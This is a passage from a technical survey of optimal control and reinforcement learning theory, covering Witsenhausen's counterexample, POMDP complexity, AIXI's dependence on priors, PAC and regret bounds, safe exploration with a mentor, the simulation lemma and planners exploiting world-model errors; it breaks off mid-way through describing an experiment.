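A claim of optimality is therefore incomplete until it names a model, a cost function and a class of policies.

If the warehouse robot actually drops boxes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, always going fast has a cost of about 8.3 and the slow policy is no longer optimal. If the car's grip is actually b = 0.5, the optimal gain is 1.17, and keeping the gain at 0.79 makes the cost about a fifth higher than the minimum.

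The choice of cost function is often fairly arbitrary. Nothing about roads implies that squared error and squared steering should have equal weight. If steering is weighted ten times as heavily, the optimal gain drops to 0.49. This also changes how much model error the car can tolerate, because it now needs grip above 0.41, rather than 0.25, to be stable.

It is less obvious that the class of policies matters, because for the car the best linear policy is also the best of all policies. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem where some nonlinear policies beat the best linear one. A quantity starts at a random value with standard deviation σ. A first controller measures it exactly and may shift it. A second controller measures the shifted quantity with noise of standard deviation 1 and subtracts its best estimate of that quantity. The cost is k² times the square of the shift, plus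 the square of what remains after the subtraction. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, as in the steering example.

For σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear policies has a cost of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves the quantity to +5 when it is positive and to −5 when it is negative, the second controller can tell almost without error which of the two it was, and the total cost is about 0.40. The first action then works partly as a signal. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) determines exactly when linear policies are optimal. They are always optimal if σ is at most 1/2. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k reaches a threshold, which is about 1.98 at σ = 5. Below the threshold, the optimal first policy is nonlinear and lies outside a very broad family of functions, which includes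 everything built from finitely many polynomial pieces. Simple approximations may still come very close to the optimal cost.

The policy class also specifies what each policy may use as input. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies a version with a longer chain of controllers. If each controller also receives the earlier measurements, linear feedback is optimal again, and in Witsenhausen's original setting the cost falls to zero.

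### Hidden states

Often the system can't observe its state even approximately. A driverless car may have no way to tell whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. In a partially observable Markov decision process, a policy must choose actions based on the history of observations or, equivalently, on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given that history. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes this as a general form of the separation principle, in which one part of the controller computes the belief and another turns it into an action.

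The Bellman equation still holds, with beliefs in place of states, and an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps still exists, but it can be hard to find. With ten possible readings per step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of readings after 20 steps. According to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved in polynomial time, but the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably even harder than the well-known NP-complete problems. Without a limit on the number of steps, some versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. The steering example avoids this difficulty because its belief is always a bell curve, which can be described by two numbers.

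Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that settling for an approximate optimum doesn't help in general. They prove that it does help under an extra assumption about the observations, called decodability. The time needed then grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, and a computer can check in polynomial time how well a given model meets the assumption. This gives the designer a usable guarantee, but one that depends on an additional premise about the sensors.

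### AIXI, an agent without a fixed model

An agent might avoid depending on a single model by considering every possible one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every environment ν that a computer program could simulate, and gives each a prior weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture.

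No computer can run AIXI because K is uncomputable, so Hutter offered it as a definition of ideal behaviour. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* called the theory parameterless and AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Theorems supported this claim by showing that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and that it has the highest average reward when the average uses the same weights. Twelve years later, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still presented AIXI as a mathematical solution of the AI problem.

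But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters in the long run, because changing the machine alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

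The main construction starts with any computable policy π, however bad, an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and a small positive number ε. Rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. A new environment behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It is a legitimate universal prior because it still gives every computable environment positive weight.

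While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the probability of the threatening environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). A deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.0099 for ε = 0.01. As long as the expected value of following π exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal action. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching prior follows π and does worse than random guessing.

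Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee competence, because every policy is provably Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. A policy's average score also depends on the prior, and under some priors even doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

Nobody is likely to choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is difficult to exclude them by a general rule. One could require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but a bad machine can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.001, it can simulate the reference machine with only about ten extra bits, and the reference machine can simulate it with a short program if π is simple. The rule also doesn't specify which machine should be the reference. *Hierarchical Solomonoff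 Induction* (2026) draws the partial lesson that no natural class of machines can permit arbitrary weights.

Hutter's position has since become more modest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, states that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over computable environments under the universal prior, not the reward in each environment. It adds that the choice of machine may matter in practice. This is still a theorem about optimality, but it relies on the prior in the way that the car's guarantee relied on its model.

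Some stronger results also hold. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly, but not the consequences of actions it never takes. In Markov decision processes where no mistake is permanent, a Bayes-optimal agent that looks further and further ahead approaches the best possible behaviour.

Otherwise the remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were real. Another method, BayesExp, approaches the optimal value on average over time in every computable environment, whatever the prior. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to take actions it rates as very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet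 the standard by falling into a trap, because its value is compared with the best still attainable from its current position.

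## Efficiency in data and computation

Value iteration and the Riccati equation both start from a finished world model. A robot in a new warehouse doesn't have one, and it may drop many boxes before it learns how fast it can carry them. An efficiency guarantee bounds either the experience a system needs before it performs well or the computation it needs to choose its actions. The same method can need little of one and a lot of the other.

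### PAC bounds and regret bounds

Most of this theory uses rewards between 0 and 1 per step instead of costs. It counts experience in samples, where a sample is one observed transition from a state to the next. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is within ε of optimal after at most n samples. For learners that have to act while they learn, the usual version allows the policy to get worse again after it has become near-optimal. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) defines this version as requiring that, with probability 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. The definition doesn't limit how badly the learner does on the exceptional steps, when they occur, or what happens in the remaining cases of probability δ.

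A regret bound limits the total loss instead. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret after T steps as

Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where r_t is the reward at step t and ρ* is the highest average reward that any policy achieves in the long run. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Regret includes every early blunder, but only as part of a sum. A regret of 100 might come from a thousand small slips or from one accident that took a hundred steps to put right. And a learner with low regret may still make occasional mistakes after a million steps, because nothing in the definition fixes a time by which it has to be competent. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that regret bounds imply PAC bounds under suitable conditions.

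Jaksch and colleagues define regret by comparing the learner with an optimal policy that starts in the same state and follows its own trajectory. PAC bounds for acting learners usually compare the learner's policy with the best policy from the learner's current state, even if the learner reached that state by mistake.

### Optimism under uncertainty

A learner that always follows its best guess may never find a better option, while one that keeps experimenting never profits from what it has found. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, showed that a simple form of optimism solves this problem. Their algorithm works as follows:

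1. The learner lists every pair of a state and an action and labels it unknown. In its world model, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step forever.
2. The learner computes the best policy for the next T steps in this model and follows it. T is the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run value.
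3. The learner records where each action leads. Once it has tried a pair K times, it labels the pair known and replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies.
4. The learner plans again with the corrected model.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in any stretch of T steps, the learner either earns an average reward within α of the optimum or tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/Rmax. Suppose for simplicity that the known pairs are exactly right. Rewards in the optimistic model are at least as high as the real ones, so the reward the learner expects is at least the true optimum. This expectation can be wrong only on runs that reach an unknown pair, and then by at most Rmax. If the learner reaches one with probability below α/Rmax, its real reward is within α of what it expected. Otherwise, it has at least that chance of learning something about an unknown pair.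 With S states and A actions there are only SA pairs to learn, so the learning has to end.

The total number of steps is polynomial in S, A, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it can still be large. The proof sets K, the number of tries of each action in each state, to about (4STRmax/ε)³. For a robot with two states, T = 10, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, K is about 512 million.

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, doesn't need a sharp line between known and unknown. It keeps a range of plausible values around each estimated probability and reward, and the ranges shrink as observations accumulate. Among all the world models within these ranges, it picks the one that allows the highest average reward. It follows the best policy for that model until it has doubled its number of visits to some state–action pair, and then recalculates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

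34 D S √(A T log(T/δ)).

D is the diameter of the environment, the longest average time needed to get from one state to another using the fastest policy for each pair. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every learner there is some environment where its expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT). Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, later reduced the upper bound to √(DSAT), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

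The constants matter, though. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound for UCRL2 stays above T until about 12 billion steps, or almost 400 years at one step per second. Until then it guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and so regret can never exceed T. The lower bound at that point is about 73,000. Both formulas grow roughly as √T, but here they differ by a factor of more than 150,000, so they are of little use for estimating how long a particular robot will take to learn.

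### Learning from a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state makes the problem easier. The learner picks a state and an action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn with the correct probabilities. The learner doesn't need to explore, and no boxes get damaged. The simplest method is to query every state-action pair equally often, treat the observed frequencies as the world model, and plan in that model.

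This takes on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, times a logarithm of SA/δ. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found this rate for estimating the values of actions. A bound from 1999, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) lists, had the seventh power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the third. At γ = 0.99, the improvement is a factor of 100 million. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the simple method finds a policy within ε of optimal at this rate for every meaningful ε.

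The factor SA appears because the learner has to sample every state-action pair, and 1/ε² appears because halving a statistical error takes four times as much data. Chen and colleagues show that a straightforward proof gives the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), because it treats the total reward as if it could vary over its full range at every step. The total reward varies less than that over a whole run, and a proof that uses this fact removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), leaving the third power.

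Suppose engineers divide a warehouse floor into 100 squares, with four possible moves from each. They set γ = 0.99, which limits total discounted reward to at most 100, and want a policy within 1 of optimal with 95% confidence. The formula gives 400 million samples. With the constants and logarithm that Zurek and Chen proved, the guarantee requires about 6.4 trillion.

They also proved a lower bound of the same order for learners that fix the number of queries in advance. A new proof was needed because an earlier one had gaps. In this example, the bound means that no such learner can succeed in every environment of this size with fewer than about 39,000 samples. The upper and lower bounds match in the mathematical sense that the ratio between them doesn't keep growing as S, A or 1/(1 − γ) increases, but that ratio is about 160 million.

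These are also worst cases. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a number H, which measures how much the starting state matters in the long run. H is small if the robot can quickly make up for a bad start. If H = 5 replaces a factor of 100, the bound drops by a factor of 20, ignoring constant factors.

The learner doesn't need an accurate estimate of every transition probability, because many of the errors average out when it computes a value. Chen and colleagues point out that when the learner only has to evaluate a given policy, the number of samples it needs can grow in proportion to S, the number of states, although the table of probabilities has S² entries.

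### The cost of planning

Value iteration takes little computation in the warehouse example. One sweep takes at most 40,000 multiplications, and about 230 sweeps reduce the error tenfold. An ordinary computer runs those 230 sweeps in well under a second, and afterwards each decision is a lookup in a table of 100 entries. By contrast, generating 6.4 trillion samples at a million per second would take 74 days.

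The balance changes when the robot can't observe its state, because planning is then hard even with a perfect model. It also changes when designers don't know T, the settling time that R-max needs as an input. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest running the algorithm with T = 1, then 2, then 3. The learner can't detect when to stop raising T, so planning eventually takes exponential time. They don't consider this serious, because it happens only after an exponential number of steps, and the learner does well long before then.

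A world model also takes more memory than a table of action values. For the warehouse, a full model has up to 40,000 probabilities, while the table has 400 entries. Model-free methods such as Q-learning store only the values and update them directly from experience. Chen and colleagues report that methods with an explicit model achieve the best possible sample rates in the main settings but use more memory and computation, while standard Q-learning doesn't achieve those rates in some of these settings. Whether any method can achieve the best rates in every setting while using less memory and computation is an open question.

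### Learning to control an unknown linear system

A linear system has infinitely many states but only n(n + p) unknown numbers, where n is the number of state variables and p is the number of control inputs. The car has two unknowns, the growth factor 1.2 and the grip b.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed a three-stage method. Engineers first run N experiments with random control inputs and fit a model by least squares. They then compute how far the model could be from the true system, and design a controller that stabilises every system within that distance. With enough experiments, the extra cost compared with the optimum is at most proportional to √((n + p)/N). The constant depends on the system, and systems that respond strongly to their inputs are easier to learn.

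Suppose the car's random steering has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gusts push the car by 10 cm per step. The theorem then requires about 20,000 experiments to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate of b within 0.1 of the truth. The usual large-sample formula gives 16. The theorem requires more because its guarantee holds for finite samples and in any number of dimensions, and because it covers the growth factor as well as b.

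In simulations by Dean and colleagues, skipping the second stage and treating the fitted model as exact often produced an unstable controller, even with plenty of data. They also criticise an earlier PAC result that used discounted costs. As with the discounted regulators described above, the controller that is optimal under those costs can be unstable, in which case even unlimited data won't help.

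If the car has to learn while driving, treating the estimate as exact can also keep it from correcting that estimate. While the controller applies u = −0.79x, the driving data show only that the error shrinks to 0.41 times its size at each step. A growth factor of 1.2 with b = 1 explains this, but so does a growth factor of 0.805 with b = 0.5, for which the best gain would be 0.50. More driving with the same controller can't separate the two explanations. To do that, the car has to depart from this steering rule, at some loss of performance.

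According to *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026), regret proportional to √T is the best possible rate in the worst case. Regret can grow much more slowly, like a power of log T, when ordinary driving is informative enough. For example, if the engineers already know the factor 1.2, they can estimate b from the same data. The paper also proves that regret grows slowly for some systems in which the cost function doesn't penalize certain control inputs. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) applies optimism to this problem by changing the cost function, so that each planning step again solves an ordinary Riccati equation. The method needs a good initial guess of the system.

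### When there are too many states to list

Most machines are not linear and have too many states for a table. Dividing each of a drone's six state variables into 20 levels gives 64 million states, for which the order-of-magnitude formula for the simulator gives 256 trillion samples instead of 400 million. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and their book deals mostly with finite tables.

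One alternative is to fix a class of policies, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, and look for the best policy in the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound of order C/ε² on the number of samples this takes, even with a simulator. Here C is the largest number of state–action pairs that policies in the class can reach at a single time step, in the worst deterministic environment. It depends on the class and not directly on the number of states. Suppose there are two actions and each sequence of actions leads to a different state. If the class contains every policy, C exceeds a million after 20 steps. A small class reduces C, but it may not contain a good policy.

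### What the bounds assume

Nearly all these bounds assume that the environment stays the same. Jaksch and colleagues relax this by restarting UCRL2 on a schedule. If the environment has ℓ different phases, regret grows as ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3), but the designer has to know ℓ to set the schedule. If the number of changes grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and it becomes useless. Ortner, Gajane and Auer's *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* also allows gradual changes, with a bound that depends on the total size of the changes. Other work allows arbitrary sequences of rewards instead of assuming that rewards are random.

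R-max and UCRL2 also assume that the learner recognises every state and knows which actions it has. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) considers a robot that has to discover some of its useful actions. A variant of R-max succeeds if the sum of the discovery probabilities over successive attempts grows without limit. If the probability on attempt t is 1/t, the sum over T attempts grows like log T, which is just fast enough to learn in polynomial time. If the probability is 1/t², the sum stays below 1.65, and no learner can be sure of ever finding the action.

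For large problems, the learner also needs a class of models that contains the true one, or a class of policies that contains an optimal one. Dean and colleagues assume that the system is exactly linear, the noise is Gaussian and sensors measure the full state. A real car is only approximately linear, because its tyres lose grip when it steers hard. The agnostic approach avoids this assumption by comparing the learner only with the best policy in its class, so its guarantee can hold even when every policy in the class is bad.

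The last assumption is that the learner can recover from mistakes. UCRL2 assumes a finite diameter, and Dean and colleagues assume that the system's state is reset to zero before each experiment.

### An environment with a trap

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell". At the first step, the learner chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 forever and the other to a state with reward 0 forever. The learner cannot undo its choice and has no information about which action leads to which state.

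Suppose the learner takes the left action with probability p. The learner's expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) if the left action is the good one, and p(T − 1) if the right action is. At least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more. So no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the observations that would show which action is good come only after the choice.

Optimism about unknown states makes irreversible mistakes more likely. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned a decent routine but has never driven into the stairwell. Under R-max, the robot's model assigns the stairwell the maximum reward forever, so if the stairwell is close enough to reach within T steps and T is large, the robot will drive down the stairs. It needs K tries to label this action known but gets only one. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that no learner without prior knowledge can guess the right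 first action here, and they regard their results as interesting mainly where every state remains reachable.

A PAC bound that compares policies from the learner's current state would not reflect the fall, and neither would the standard that BayesExp meets. Plaut and colleagues reject this kind of score for high-stakes uses.

### Resets, safe policies and help

The usual solution is to assume that someone regularly returns the learner to a starting state. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound of about √(HSAT) for runs of H steps each, once T is large enough. Resets are easy in a simulator, but then the guarantee depends on the simulator being accurate. In the physical world, someone can carry an undamaged robot back to its starting point, but can't undo a collision with a pedestrian.

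Designers can also supply knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy they know to be safe. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) presents a method for linear systems with safety constraints that starts from an optimistic policy and scales it back until it is verifiably safe. The method's regret over T steps grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for earlier methods in several dimensions. But it guarantees the constraints only with a chosen probability, while the earlier methods guaranteed them for every allowed disturbance.

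The remaining option is to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the learner a mentor who can show it what to do in the current state. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, because small risks accumulate. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 100,000 steps. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the learner can ask less and less often while its total extra risk goes to zero.

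The 2025 paper extends this to earning high reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. The learner works out its default action, takes it if it has already seen the mentor do so in a similar enough state, and otherwise asks the mentor. In "Heaven or Hell" it asks at the first step. This works only if an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states, and if the learner can measure similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

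The number of questions also rises steeply with n, the number of dimensions that describe a state. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, a learner that runs for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them in one dimension and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues think that starting with recorded examples could greatly improve these rates, since their learner begins with none and learns only by asking.

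## How accurate the world model must be

A world model will be wrong somewhere, whether it comes from engineers' test drives or from the system's own exploration. Some guarantees hold even when the error is large. The steering rule, for example, keeps the car stable at any grip between about 0.25 and 2.8, so a rough estimate of grip is enough. But a guarantee about total reward over a long run can require a model that is accurate to within a small fraction of a per cent.

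Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match the real environment. A model can do well on one measure of fidelity and badly on another, so the term means little without specifying which predictions count and over what range of conditions.

### One step, many steps and the decision

The easiest thing to measure is one-step error. An engineer gives the model a recorded state and action, and compares its prediction with the state that actually came next. But planners need predictions further ahead, and they usually get them by feeding each predicted state back into the model. Suppose every single prediction is off by at most e, and the model multiplies any error in its input by at most L. After K steps the prediction is off by at most

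e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)),

because the earliest error has passed through the model K − 1 more times, the next one K − 2 times, and so on. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), which gives a short proof, concludes that one-step accuracy controls planning only indirectly.

If the one-step error e is 1 cm and the prediction runs for K = 20 steps, then with L = 1 the prediction is off by at most 20 cm. For a car that follows a fixed list of steering commands, L is 1.2 and the bound is 1.87 m, enough to put the car in another lane. If the prediction includes the feedback controller, L is 0.41 and the error never exceeds 1.7 cm, however long the run. The bound for the same one-step error can therefore differ by a factor of about 100, depending on how the system uses the model.

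According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is normally above 1 in chaotic systems and when robots push and grasp objects. The paper proposes training a model to predict the state after K steps directly from the whole list of actions. This stops errors in one prediction from feeding into the next, but it helps only if the single long prediction is more accurate than the chain of short ones.

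The accuracy of a predicted trajectory may not determine whether the system chooses well. The warehouse robot from the section on optimality should carry boxes slowly whenever the probability of dropping one at the fast speed is above about 0.123. If the true probability is 0.2 and the model's estimate is 0.4, the robot still correctly chooses the slow speed despite the large error. If the true probability is 0.13 and the estimate is 0.12, the much smaller error makes the robot wrongly choose the fast speed, although this raises its total cost only from 10 to about 10.5.

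*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) turned this idea into a definition. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and value functions. A model that meets this standard can save memory and computation by leaving out the colour of the boxes, for instance, but it may be useless for a new task in which colour matters.

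Most learned models are trained to predict accurately. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found in experiments that the likelihood a model assigns to the observed next states does not always correlate with control performance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys proposed remedies.

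### The simulation lemma

The standard result connecting one-step error to total reward is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no discounted total exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Let p be the real transition probabilities and p̂ the model's, and suppose that for every state and action

Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε.

This sum is the L1 distance. It counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model assigns too little and once where it assigns too much, so ε = 0.001 means the model puts at most 1/2,000 of the probability on the wrong outcomes.

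Now fix a policy. Let J(s) be its real value from state s and Ĵ(s) its value in the model. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the two Bellman equations differ only in what comes afterwards:

J(s) − Ĵ(s) = γ Σ (p − p̂) Ĵ(s′) + γ Σ p (J(s′) − Ĵ(s′)).

The part with p − p̂ is the effect of getting one step wrong. Misplacing a probability of ε/2 can change the average of Ĵ by at most ε/2 times the range of Ĵ, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). The remaining part is an average of the differences in later states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest difference in any state. Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

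D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

If every policy's score in the model is within D of its score in reality, a system that plans in the model can score up to 2D less in reality than the truly optimal policy. The truly optimal policy scores at most D less in the model than in reality. The planned policy scores at least as well as the truly optimal one in the model, and at most D less in reality than in the model.

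Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic at long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further ε of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least (1 − ε/2)^t of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, and summing over time gives

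D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For ε = 0.001, the bounds on the loss from planning in the model are as follows.

| Discount γ | Largest possible total reward | Loss, classic bound | Loss, Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 666 |

At γ = 0.999, the classic bound guarantees almost nothing, and the better bound still allows the system to lose two thirds of the reward.

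No proof can improve on Lobel and Parr's bound for the value of a single policy, because they give an example that reaches it. In a version of that example, the model predicts that a machine will earn 1 per step forever, but the real machine has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.999, the model gives a value of 1,000, but the true value is 667. Because the bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better results have to come from training models differently, not from a sharper analysis.

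The loss in the example is so large because the breakdown is permanent. The bound is much smaller for a robot that can recover quickly from mishaps, as is the number of samples a learner needs. This is because one factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the proof stands for the difference in value between the best and the worst state. If that difference is at most 5 in the model under the policies in question, the bound on the loss at γ = 0.999 falls from 999 to about 5. So a designer needs to know the probability of irreversible events very accurately, but can be much less careful about the rest of the model.

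It is also hard to show that ε is as small as 0.001. If the robot drops a box with probability 0.2, an engineer would have to estimate that probability to within 0.0005, which takes about 2.5 million trials at 95% confidence. The lemma requires the same accuracy for every state and action, including those that nobody has tried. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma, whose bound has one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. An engineer may therefore learn very little about a policy that swerves from a model fitted to the logs of cautious drivers.

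### Why linear control is more forgiving

In the steering problem, small model errors do much less harm. Suppose the real grip is 1, but the engineers estimate it as 0.9 and design the controller as if the estimate were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. Their gain is then 0.84 instead of 0.79, and the total cost is only 0.4% above the minimum.

| Error in the estimated grip | Extra cost |
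|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1.9% |

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that for linear systems with quadratic costs in general, the loss grows with the square of the model error, provided the error is small enough. Doubling the error therefore roughly quadruples the loss. The result holds both for controllers that receive the exact state and for those that estimate it with a Kalman filter.

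This is because the cost is a smooth function of the gain, and the best gain is at its minimum. A small error in the model changes the gain proportionately, but near the minimum the cost hardly depends on the gain. For the car, the completed square from the section on optimality shows that using a gain k adds exactly (1 + P)(k − 0.79)² times the sum of all the squared errors x(t)² to the cost. That sum is finite as long as the controller is stable.

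The warehouse robot can't make a slightly wrong choice in this way, because it has only two speeds. If its model uses a drop probability of 0.12, the robot loses about 0.5 when the true probability is 0.13 and about 1.2 when it is 0.14. Once the model error is large enough to change the robot's choice, the loss grows linearly with any further error, not quadratically.

With N experiments, the error in the estimated model typically shrinks as 1/√N, so by the square law the loss from certainty equivalence shrinks as 1/N. For the more cautious method of Dean and colleagues, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√N.

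But certainty equivalence fails badly when the error is large. If the engineers assume a grip of 1 and the road's grip is 0.3, the cost is about three times the minimum, and if the grip is below 0.25, the cost is infinite. Mania and colleagues point out that no single error threshold works for every system. If steering has only a very weak effect, a tiny error in the estimate can produce a model in which steering has no effect, and then the design equations have no solution. They agree that with moderate uncertainty it is better to design for a set of models than for a single estimate. Their theorem also assumes that the real system is linear, so it covers errors in the model's numbers but not in the form of its equation.

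### How planning selects a model's mistakes

The simulation lemma bounds the error for any policy, but a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. That prediction may be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates its reward.

Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and a model estimates their values with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 1,000 plans, the highest averages about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in a paper on business decisions. A planner that searches through more plans is more likely to find one that the model overrates.

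A world model's good average accuracy gives little protection. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that a learning agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in principle, such opportunities nearly always exist. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some two policies in the wrong order. If the designer allows any small change to the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of all the policies is exactly right or it rates them all as equal. This is because if some small change to a policy raises its real value and lowers its predicted value, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values always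 rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the rankings then agree completely. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't imply that a planner will find the misranked pair or that the mistake will be serious, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before the model's ranking of some pair of policies might differ from the true ranking by more than a chosen amount in each direction. For ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is about 46 steps. Making the model four times as accurate roughly doubles this horizon.

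Experiments show how large the effect can be. Many recent world models are neural networks that turn a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list will change. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three published models of this kind. In one task, an agent has to get through a door into the next room. The planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal, generates 300 similar sequences, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

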